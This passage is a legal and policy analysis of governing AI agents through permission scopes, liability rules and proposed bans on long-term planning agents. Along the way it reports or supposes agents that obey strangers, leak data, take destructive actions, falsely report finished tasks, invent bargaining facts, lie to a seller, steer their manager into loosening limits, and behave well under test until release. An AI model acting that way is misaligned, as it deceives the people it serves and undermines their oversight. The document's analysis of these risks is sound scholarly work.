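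Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price or size looks like an error. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for sharing some of them with another broker, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies equally to orders entered by a person or an algorithm, and a broker can comply without knowing what either is trying to achieve.

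The SEC first enforced the rule against the trading firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had not linked the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating to its firm-wide capital thresholds. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. A working cap on that account would have prevented much of the loss, whether or not the software had goals. But the rule was already in force and Knight already had capital thresholds, so a hard limit evidently works only if it is connected to the right account.

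The comparison is weaker for agents on the open web. An order to an American stock exchange goes through a broker, so the SEC knows whom to hold responsible for the controls. An agent that spends money usually goes through a bank or card network, which could apply similar controls, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files may have no such intermediary.

### China's three classes of decision

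On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents jointly with the country's economic planning commission and industry ministry. In the regulator's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks, including unauthorized actions.

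Item 6 of the Opinions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries among three kinds of decision: those reserved to the user, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent makes by itself. Agents must not exceed the user's authorization, and users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them.

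Item 6 does not assign particular decisions to classes. The laboratory's policy lets only people add a seller, requires the manager's authorization for a $1,200 purchase, and leaves a $600 order for gloves to the agent. Giving the manager the final say over the glove order is easy if the seller accepts cancellations, but having the final say means much less for an email the agent has already sent. If users are to have the final say in practice, agents should not make irreversible decisions alone.

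Accounts differ on how much force the Opinions have. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions". Geopolitechs' commentary makes them sound more like law, since it tells companies in sensitive sectors that they will face filing requirements, testing and product recalls.

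The text supports the weaker reading. Item 6 specifies no penalty or enforcer. Item 11 mentions filing, testing and recalls, but regulators are to use these measures in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so their power to use them must come from elsewhere. China's Administrative Penalty Law also allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create administrative penalties, and "opinions" are none of these. An agency therefore could not fine a company merely for breaching item 6, but it could follow item 6 when writing binding rules.

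For now, China's binding law on AI consists mostly of general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI governance into statute but set no detailed duties, and that China is still considering a comprehensive AI law. In December 2026, the law professor Zhao Jingwu, writing in 法治网's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, still considered liability for agents a hard, unsolved problem. He proposed dividing cybersecurity duties among developers, providers, deployers and users according to how much each actually controls the risk.

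In November, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with agents installed, 赵 (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. The notice calls for tighter management of how these agents use permissions and for changes to the tests that telecom devices undergo before they connect to the network. It also encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps. Two days earlier, twenty organizations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, had launched a voluntary pledge that includes guarding against agents that exceed their authority, according to 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？*.

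### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would use authorization to give AI agents access as well as to limit them. It centers on the "custodial user agent", which acts for a user under authorization that is express, limited in scope and revocable. According to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Warner's office, such agents would have a right to enter certain large online platforms securely. In return, they would have to show websites that they hold valid authorization, protect users' data and act with a duty of loyalty to their users. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust.

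The duty of loyalty would cover conflicts of interest that a permission scope misses. Suppose the laboratory's agent always buys gloves from the one approved seller that pays the agent's developer a commission, at $600 for a quantity that another approved seller offers for $500. Every order passes the gateway. A court could find a breach of loyalty from the commission and the prices alone, without deciding whether the software favored anybody. Warner's office describes agents as acting "in service of a defined goal", but the duties would rest on the agent's relation to its user, who may well have defined the goal.

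The proposal also bears on whether a user's permission is enough. The manager can let the agent use her account with a seller, but the seller may not want software shopping on its site. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues that a user's clear and specific authorization should suffice, because otherwise a click that is legal for the user would become illegal when her agent makes it for her. 冀 reports that in August 2026 an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site.

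Requiring platforms to consent too would add another chance to stop a dangerous agent, but it would also let platforms keep out competitors' agents, which is 冀's main worry. China's November notice gives app developers a chance to state their position, while Warner would give agents a right to enter the largest platforms.

### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses authority to define what an autonomous agent is. The definition depends on the mandate, a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate by an act of authorization and can revoke it. An agent is delegated while a mandate is in operation and autonomous when there is none.

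On this account, an agent's autonomy doesn't depend on where its goals came from. If a company builds an agent, gives it goals and then gives up all authority over how it pursues them, the agent is autonomous even though every goal came from the company. A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is a delegated agent, even if it is advertised as autonomous. Owning an agent doesn't make it a delegated one, since an owner may be able to switch it off without having any authority over what it does.

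If the laboratory's agent runs unattended for a month, it has a high level of autonomy in the sense that it acts without step-by-step approval. Ferreira uses "autonomous" differently and would still call the agent delegated, because the laboratory can change or withdraw its mandate. A law may need to refer both to an agent's level of autonomy, to describe how closely anyone supervises it, and to its mandate, to identify on whose behalf it acts.

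A legislature could use this account without deciding whether machines have goals. One of Ferreira's conditions for counting a system as an agent, "standing intent", is close to having goals, but a system too simple to be an agent can still hold a mandate. He calls this a delegated system. His example is a thermostat, whose setting is a minimal mandate from the person who chose it. A statute could regulate delegated systems without addressing intent, and it could exclude thermostats by adding a condition such as the power to spend money.

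The paper is purely theoretical, and its definition has an awkward consequence. If the manager withdraws the purchasing policy but nobody disables the key, the agent has no mandate, so by definition it becomes autonomous just when the laboratory wants it to stop. Ferreira responds by distinguishing revoking the mandate, which ends the agent's entitlement to act, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. He wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down and who is responsible for it when no principal is. A statute would also have to decide whether a principal retains authority if she has the right to revoke it but has lost the means, for instance because the agent has copied itself to computers she cannot find.

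### Vague grants

Most users will type something like "keep supplies in stock" and click "allow" rather than write ten clauses. Ji concedes that a blanket authorization may not fit the task an agent later performs, and Zhao Jingwu points out that some users cannot understand what a permission will lead to. Zhao would have developers and providers explain an operation's purpose and risks in simple terms, and would use logs to settle later disputes over what happened.

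Ferreira describes how a vague grant goes wrong. The agent has to translate its mandate into intentions, constraints and priorities. "Take care of my travel" may become a standing intention to book trips, a spending cap and a preference for punctuality, and the user may have meant something else. He calls the resulting shortfall agency loss. It is the value, judged by the mandate, of the best action the agent had authority to take, minus the value of what it did:

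L = V(best authorized action) − V(action taken)

The laboratory's agent would incur agency loss if it misread its limit as $100 and let the gloves run out, or if it stayed within its limits but bought three years' supply. Ferreira scores actions outside the agent's authority separately, as violations, so a bargain price on a centrifuge would not count in the agent's favor. Measuring agency loss requires someone to specify which outcomes matter under the mandate, and a vague mandate leaves this unclear. Agency loss would therefore be a poor basis for a fine, whereas a court could apply clause 4 of the laboratory's policy without much difficulty.

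Legislators can reduce the problem by supplying default terms. A grant of authority might lapse after 90 days and exclude permanent deletions and purchases above a set amount, unless the user chose otherwise. Ferreira's account suggests a rule for interpreting any instructions that remain unclear. Of the actions that would do the job adequately, he prefers the one that changes least, costs least and is easiest to undo. Under that rule, "keep supplies in stock" covers buying a box of gloves but not a centrifuge.

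### Agents that instruct other agents

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents. Under Ferreira's rule, authority can shrink but not grow along such a chain, so the receiving agent may act only within the authority the delegating agent granted it. Where several parties set hard limits, the agent may do only what all of them allow. If the laboratory caps a purchase at $1,000 and its card issuer caps a payment at $800, the agent can pay at most $800 at a time.

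Applying this rule to each agent separately is not enough. Suppose the laboratory dropped clause 7 and the purchasing agent gave three helpers a monthly limit of $4,000 each. No helper would have more authority than the purchasing agent, but together they could spend $12,000 a month. To prevent this, the helpers would have to share one budget, which the gateway can enforce only if it can trace each helper's key back to the original grant.

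Instructions also lose detail as they pass from one agent to the next. Ferreira warns that agents may misread permissions, duplicate one another's actions or produce a result that nobody authorized, even when each step looks permissible. It then becomes hard to reconstruct who was responsible, and 虎嗅网 considers this the least developed part of China's emerging system. Contract law, which has long had rules on electronic agents, governs whether the laboratory must pay for what a helper ordered.

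### Agents that obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested agents that had email accounts, lasting memory, chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, sometimes in good faith and sometimes as attackers. Agents complied with people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Some were vulnerable to impersonation, and some reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

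Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Under Ferreira's rule, an agent would treat something as an instruction only if it came from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. It would treat a command on a web page only as evidence about the page. Clause 6 of the laboratory's policy adopts the same rule, but it is the one clause the payment gateway cannot enforce, because the gateway receives the agent's order but not the conversation that led to it.

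The gateway refuses the order if a stranger persuades the agent to send gloves to another address, but it approves the order if a seller's email persuades the agent to buy $900 worth of gloves that nobody needs. The laboratory could narrow this gap by having the gateway check the inventory for a matching shortage, which works because the agent cannot edit the inventory. It would need a separate control on outgoing messages to stop the agent from revealing the database's contents. These controls limit what a deceived agent can do, but they don't stop people from deceiving it.

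### Acts that nobody may delegate

Under some proposals, no one could authorize an AI agent to perform certain acts. China's class of decisions reserved to the user leaves room for such a rule, and the law on human agents has similar ones. In common law countries, a person generally cannot have an agent swear an affidavit for her. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have barred federal funding for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. Ferreira would also bar an agent from changing its own limits. The agent may learn to work better within its authority, but only explicit approval should change that authority.

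A ban of this kind avoids much of the trouble with permissions. Nobody has to decide whether a vague grant covers the act, because no grant can, and a helper cannot inherit a power that its principal could not give. A stranger may still deceive the agent, but a gateway can refuse the act without checking who asked for it.

A law that reserved every medical or financial decision for the user would take help away from the people who need an agent most. 冀 mentions older people who use agents to register at a hospital and disabled people who use them to operate complicated apps. That is a reason to keep the list of reserved decisions short, and to name specific acts that are irreversible and could do great harm rather than whole areas of life.

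Even when an act is reserved for a person, an agent can gather the options, recommend one and fill in the form, so that the person only has to confirm. The laboratory's manager must choose every new seller herself, but the agent can still send her only one name. The approval checkpoints in Singapore's framework for AI agents have the same problem.

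## Rules that hold people responsible whatever the machine intends

The laboratory's gateway checks orders but has no access to the messages that lead up to them. Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells an approved seller that the laboratory is a registered charity, and gets $600 worth of gloves for $480. The order passes every check. When the seller finds out, it wants the missing $120 and may also want to hold someone responsible. Nobody at the laboratory knew about the message, and philosophers would disagree about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

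One way to handle the case is to judge the people who built, deployed and used the agent, without considering the agent's mind. A court would ask what they did, what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. Courts have long practice at this because they cannot read human minds either, and corporations do not have minds.

### What intent does in law

*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, surveys mostly American doctrine and explains that intent serves a different purpose in each branch of law. In contract law, it separates binding promises from mere talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed a paper selling his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale regardless of what he privately meant, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously.

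In tort law, which covers most claims for compensation, a person who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it, even without wanting it. Negligence requires no intent, only a failure to take reasonable care. A manufacturer may also owe damages for a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The standards for negligence and defective design are objective, meaning that they judge conduct against an external measure, whatever the person was thinking.

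Criminal law is less flexible because most serious offenses require mens rea, a specified mental state. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, ranks four kinds: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent one should have noticed the risk but didn't. Juries usually infer these states from circumstances, and since 1909 American courts have convicted corporations by imputing an employee's state of mind to them. Even so, a conviction expresses moral blame, unlike an order to repay $120.

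### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. They warn that where liability depends on the actor's intention, a company could escape it by giving a program the work an employee used to do. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Similarly, the highest statutory damages for copyright infringement, up to $150,000 per work, require willfulness.

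They next borrow two techniques that the law already uses. The first is to ascribe intention, with courts presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to hold the people responsible for the program to an objective standard, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, courts would ask whether those who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of trustees and other fiduciaries, a company that uses software for the work would have to meet the same high standard.

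Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to look for a subjective state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how others would take them, since speakers who fear punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fall silent out of fear.

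This last step is the weakest, because Ayres and Balkin insist that people always bear the liability. A company that must pay for carelessly generated accusations may block its model from discussing politicians' crimes at all, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear him, which is true but doesn't cover a company that was only careless.

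Their treatment of false accusations shows how the standard would work. If a user asks a language model what crimes a person has committed and it invents some, a court should treat the model as a product rather than as a journalist who ought to have checked his sources. The court should ask whether the model's designers chose the training material carefully, tested for such errors, filtered them out and warned users. In the laboratory's case, the seller's lawyer would ask whether the agent's developer had tested it for false statements to suppliers and whether the laboratory had supervised it sensibly, and a court could answer both questions without finding that the agent lied.

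The rule depends less on the premise that AI lacks intentions than the title suggests. The same loophole exists if an agent has intentions that nobody can prove, so someone who believes AI has goals could reject the premise and still support the rule.

### Intent as a tool, and two experiments

Gervais and Nay think it is misguided to deny that AI systems can have intentions and trace everything back to a human, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of this response. They also reject the opposite response of treating the systems as emerging legal persons. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on anyone's inner life, and that a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular doctrine it is applying. A court might then treat the conduct as intentional in tort but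 not in criminal law.

They propose that courts weigh five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists toward an objective, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. The list is really about when the people behind a system should answer for it, rather than about intent. Opacity belongs on the list only for that reason, since a system that nobody can explain is no more likely to have meant what it did. Because the factors have no fixed weights, a company would also have little idea, before releasing a product, how a case would come out.

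Persistence matters because courts already treat it as evidence of purpose in people. A man who tries a stranger's door, then the window, then the skylight is probably trying to get inside. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents persist in this way.

In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while parts of the test environment repeatedly failed. Software components were missing, the agent lacked permission to use some files, network ports conflicted, and configuration files became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of the failures varied at random over 50 trials. The agent almost never repeated a failed command. It usually changed its approach, sometimes by switching programming languages, and it did not substitute a different goal in any trial, even when it gave up. It finished more often when all four kinds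 of failure were active than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this happened because small fixes could not work and the agent had to start again with a new design.

The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software license 100 times. One was told to minimize cost, keep its options flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a script. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the agents produced contract terms that their instructions didn't mention. Without being told to, they also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to improve their bargaining position. This makes it fairly believable that the purchasing agent would falsely claim charitable status.

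Both experiments have serious limits. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, generated the design, ran the trials and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. The paper doesn't name the model it tested or give completion rates, and there was no human comparison group. An agent that keeps to the one task in its instructions may be showing obedience more than purpose. A perfect record of agreement is also ambiguous, since a good negotiator sometimes refuses a deal.

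Still, the results show goal-directed behavior, which a goal deflationist can accept without granting that the agents had goals. Gervais and Nay apply the results mainly to human responsibility. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and once developers and deployers know that agents work around obstacles and make up facts in negotiations, they can hardly call the next such incident a freak accident. A company that refuses to test its agent to avoid finding out may be no better off, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

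### Agreement from different premises

Ayres and Balkin deny that AI has humanlike intentions, while Gervais and Nay think lawmakers don't need to know whether it does. Both pairs would hold people and companies responsible for what AI agents do, based on foreseeable risk and the care people took, without making the agents legal persons. This is good evidence that lawmakers can write rules on compensation before anyone settles the dispute over machine goals. The law on dangerous animals provides some older evidence. A dog may well have goals, but its owner pays for the bite because he kept a dog he knew was dangerous.

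This agreement is limited. Neither paper presents the view of a committed goal realist, who might accept the same liability rules and still want inspectors to look inside the system. The papers also disagree about criminal law. Ayres and Balkin would replace any requirement of purpose or knowledge with a standard of reasonable care. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching mens rea too far could discredit criminal law, and they would keep prosecution for reckless deployment and similar cases.

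A system's behavior also remains relevant. A laboratory that has good reason to think its agent will work around a spending limit must take more care than one whose agent merely makes arithmetic mistakes. Part of the dispute over whether AI has goals therefore becomes a question of foreseeability, but a court can answer it from test results and incident reports.

### Contracts, chatbots and the autonomy defense

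Congress let people make contracts through software without deciding whether software has intentions. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or respond to records without a person's review at the time. The definition doesn't mention goals or intent, and the law firm Baker McKenzie considers it broad enough for modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

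The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so courts turn to ordinary agency law. The laboratory must pay for the gloves if it authorized the agent to buy them, or if its own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe it had. The same questions apply if the purchasing agent passes an order to a helper. The seller would have a good case if the laboratory had allowed such delegation or had held the helper out as its buyer, and a much weaker one if the helper was a stranger's program using a stolen key. Gervais and Nay add that a principal who gives a broad instruction, such as "negotiate the best available terms", normally bears the risk of how the agent interprets it.

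Sometimes a contract's validity depends on what a party knew, and a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. B2C2's programmer had set the program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it lacked market data. An oversight at Quoine cut off the data, and the program sold ether to other customers at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known it, but no person had known about the trades when they happened.

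The majority asked whether the programmer, from when he wrote the program up to the trades, knew that someone would accept such a price only by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The answer was no, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, a test that makes the programmer's foresight much less important.

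The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, and the judges stressed that these programs did only what people had programmed them to do. The test works poorly for a language model because nobody wrote code that makes the purchasing agent claim to be a charity, so a court that asked what the programmer knew would probably learn nothing. Mance's question could still be answered, since a reasonable buyer who saw the message would know that it was false.

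In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false statement without having to decide whether the chatbot believed it. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

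California has now barred a similar argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a civil suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since proving that the AI acted on its own would not help the defendant, a court never has to decide whether it did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labor federation among the bill's supporters and its Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that the plaintiff must still prove that the system caused the harm, and that the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault.

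The statute runs against a common intuition. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at about 80 as a cause of the loss and the user at 42. In a second study, with a little over 50 people in each group, the answers depended on who had chosen the method:

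| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user sets the goal and the AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

Whether the AI also chose its own goal made no significant difference. The participants were online and read short stories, while a jury would hear evidence and instructions from a judge. But jurors with the same intuition could be lenient toward a user when they decide what she could have foreseen, and the California law allows this. Companies that develop AI may benefit less from this intuition, because participants in a further study also judged the developer to be a major cause, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

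Texas took a different approach on the same day. Its Responsible AI Governance Act emphasizes intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. The relevant intent is that of the people who develop or deploy a system, so the Texas law doesn't take a position on machine goals either. But it will miss a lot of harm that nobody intended.

### Laws that declare what AI is not

Some legislatures have answered part of the philosophical question by statute. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying legal personhood to AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognizing AI as a person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying or owning property.

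These laws don't settle whether AI has goals, because legal personhood doesn't depend on having them. A corporation is a legal person even though it has no mind of its own, and a crow plainly seems to want things without being a legal person. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is also a separate matter, since someone who believes an AI system has goals may still think it feels nothing. Denying AI personhood is useful because it makes it harder for a company to shift blame onto its software. Declaring whether AI is sentient adds little to that, and it commits the state to a factual claim that later evidence might contradict.

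Software that is denied legal personhood can still act through a company. Gervais and Nay note that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person, and it can own property and sign contracts.

### Defendants who are missing or broke

Liability comes after the harm, although the threat of paying damages may make a company careful beforehand. California, for example, did not sue OpenAI until months after the break-in at issue. Kolt (2026), who applies the economics and law of agency to AI, warns that the usual ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not be effective for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

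In a 2026 article introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan sorts deployments of AI agents into three groups: those where one firm builds and deploys the agent, those where two known parties share the work, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests each group against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail in the third group because there is no responsible party to sue.

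She thinks making the agent a legal person wouldn't help. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question and replace. An ownerless agent has no officeholder, so a plaintiff could name it in a lawsuit, but it would have no representative or assets, and a court would have no way to stop it.

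Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and trucks. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with three tiers. The highest tier requires a surety bond, so that money is available even if the owner has none. Registration would be voluntary, with legal protections as the incentive. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance and pooled compensation funds.

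A voluntary registry will mostly attract people a court could have found anyway. Reaching the others would probably require banks and large platforms to turn away unregistered agents, as ports can turn away ships without papers. AI Frontiers discusses the related idea of limiting what agents can do within the financial system so that rogue ones cannot acquire large sums.

### Duties on the agent itself

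*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes preventing illegal acts by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers and deployers, at least in high-stakes settings, to use agents designed to obey those duties. A law-following agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law. The need is greatest in government, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A human employee may refuse an unlawful order, so an official who planned to abuse power might prefer software that would never refuse.

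Under current law, an AI agent cannot break the law, because legal duties apply only to persons. O'Keefe (2025) concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling an AI agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. Infants and people in comas already have rights without duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no contradiction in the reverse. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

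A legislature could avoid this novelty by asking whether an act would have been illegal if a human had done it, as some frontier AI statutes do. O'Keefe thinks this fiction will become less convincing as agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The fiction also cannot support rules written only for AI, and it complicates compensation through vicarious liability. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so the principal of an agent with no duties would not be vicariously liable for what the agent does. Courts could extend the fiction to vicarious liability, and even without that, the laboratory might be liable for its own carelessness in supervising the agent.

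Duties on the agent address the complaint that liability comes too late, but they help less when the defendant can't be found. An agent that refuses to commit fraud will still refuse after its owner has disappeared. But someone who wants an agent that will commit crimes may use one without the safeguard or remove it, and fining an agent that owns nothing is pointless. The duties therefore depend on rules for developers and deployers, which the state can enforce.

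O'Keefe and colleagues write of giving agents "a strong motivation to obey the law", which is how a goal realist would put it. A deflationist could read the phrase as meaning a reliable tendency to refuse illegal instructions. A regulator could test for refusals on either reading.

### Crimes that require a guilty mind

Many criminal laws cannot apply to an agent until someone decides how to handle mens rea, the mental state an offense requires. The Model Penal Code makes it an offense to make a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, if the person knew it was false or was reckless about it. The purchasing agent's message to the glove seller was a misleading written statement made to obtain property. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways to handle the requirement of knowledge or recklessness, and doubt that the agent's "real" mental state is even the right question.

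A court could infer the mental state from outward signs, as it does with people. It might presume that an agent knows the information it was given for the task. If the inventory database describes the laboratory as part of a state university, and the agent read that entry before writing to the seller, the court would presume it knew that the laboratory was not a charity. The principal's instructions and the developer's training methods would be evidence of what the agent intended. All three positions on machine goals can accept this kind of presumption because it rests on recorded facts.

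Courts could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A line about claiming charitable status to get the discount would be strong evidence of intent. Its absence would prove much less, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, since researchers have found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may one day show whether the agent foresaw a result and counted it as a reason to act. A realist would find that evidence the most persuasive, but a deflationist might doubt that it showed an intention.

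The remaining option is to drop the mental element, so that an agent would break its own version of the law whenever it committed the forbidden act. A law-following agent would then never make a false statement to get someone else's property. This is the cleanest way to leave machine goals out, and it makes sense for a design requirement because the seller loses $120 whether or not the agent is to blame.

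Mens rea also protects honest mistakes, and a rule without it loses that protection. If the laboratory had been a charity until last month and nobody had updated the database, the agent would break the rule by repeating the only information it had. An agent under such a strict duty might refuse to fill in any form it could not verify. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest a softer rule, which the agent breaks only if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The agent that had read the correct entry would still break this rule, but the agent with the outdated record would not.

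## The case for naming goals or long-term planning in the law

Autonomy levels, permission scopes and liability rules restrict what an agent does or hold someone liable for it. Some AI researchers think that, for the most capable systems, such rules restrict the wrong thing or apply too late. They think the danger comes from systems that pursue a goal over months or years, and they want statutes to name that feature.

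Suppose the purchasing agent's maker had trained it to minimize a laboratory's spending over a whole year. The approval requirement makes this harder, because prices often go back up before the manager signs. The agent is permitted to write her a weekly stock report, and it starts listing every bargain the laboratory missed while an order waited for her. After four months she raises the approval threshold from $1,000 to $10,000. The reports were accurate, the agent never attempted a purchase that the payment gateway would refuse, and a court would struggle to find a wrong. Any objection would have to be to the plan that connects the reports. A far more capable agent might plan a way around the gateway itself, and nobody could then enforce its permission scope.

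### A ban on building long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes stopping developers from building the most capable "long-term planning agents". Its authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The definition, which Michael Cohen discussed in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, covers an algorithm that is "designed to produce plans" and prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The central example is a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and training adjusts it to earn more.

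Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced system built to maximize its reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop, if it gets the chance, because people may withhold the reward. They think long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive. They also doubt that testing would reveal the danger, since a sufficiently capable agent could recognize a test and behave well until its release. They therefore want to ban building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

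In the interview, Cohen said a legislature might write the definition into law and then choose proxies for capability. Experts would list the abilities that could let an agent escape human control and estimate what resources and training would produce them. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest for deciding which agents are too dangerous is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Cohen called training compute a crude measure and did not commit to a threshold.

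Compute is at least easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and the result by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A regulator could check the developer's reported compute against the chip owner's records.

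A limit on compute alone would cover every large model, whether or not it plans over the long term. The definition of a long-term planning agent makes the ban narrower. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act no more capably than the people they imitate. This is the best drafting argument for naming long-term planning, since a legislature that fears a few dangerous planners but won't describe them must either leave them alone or ban many other systems too.

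### What the word "goal" commits the law to

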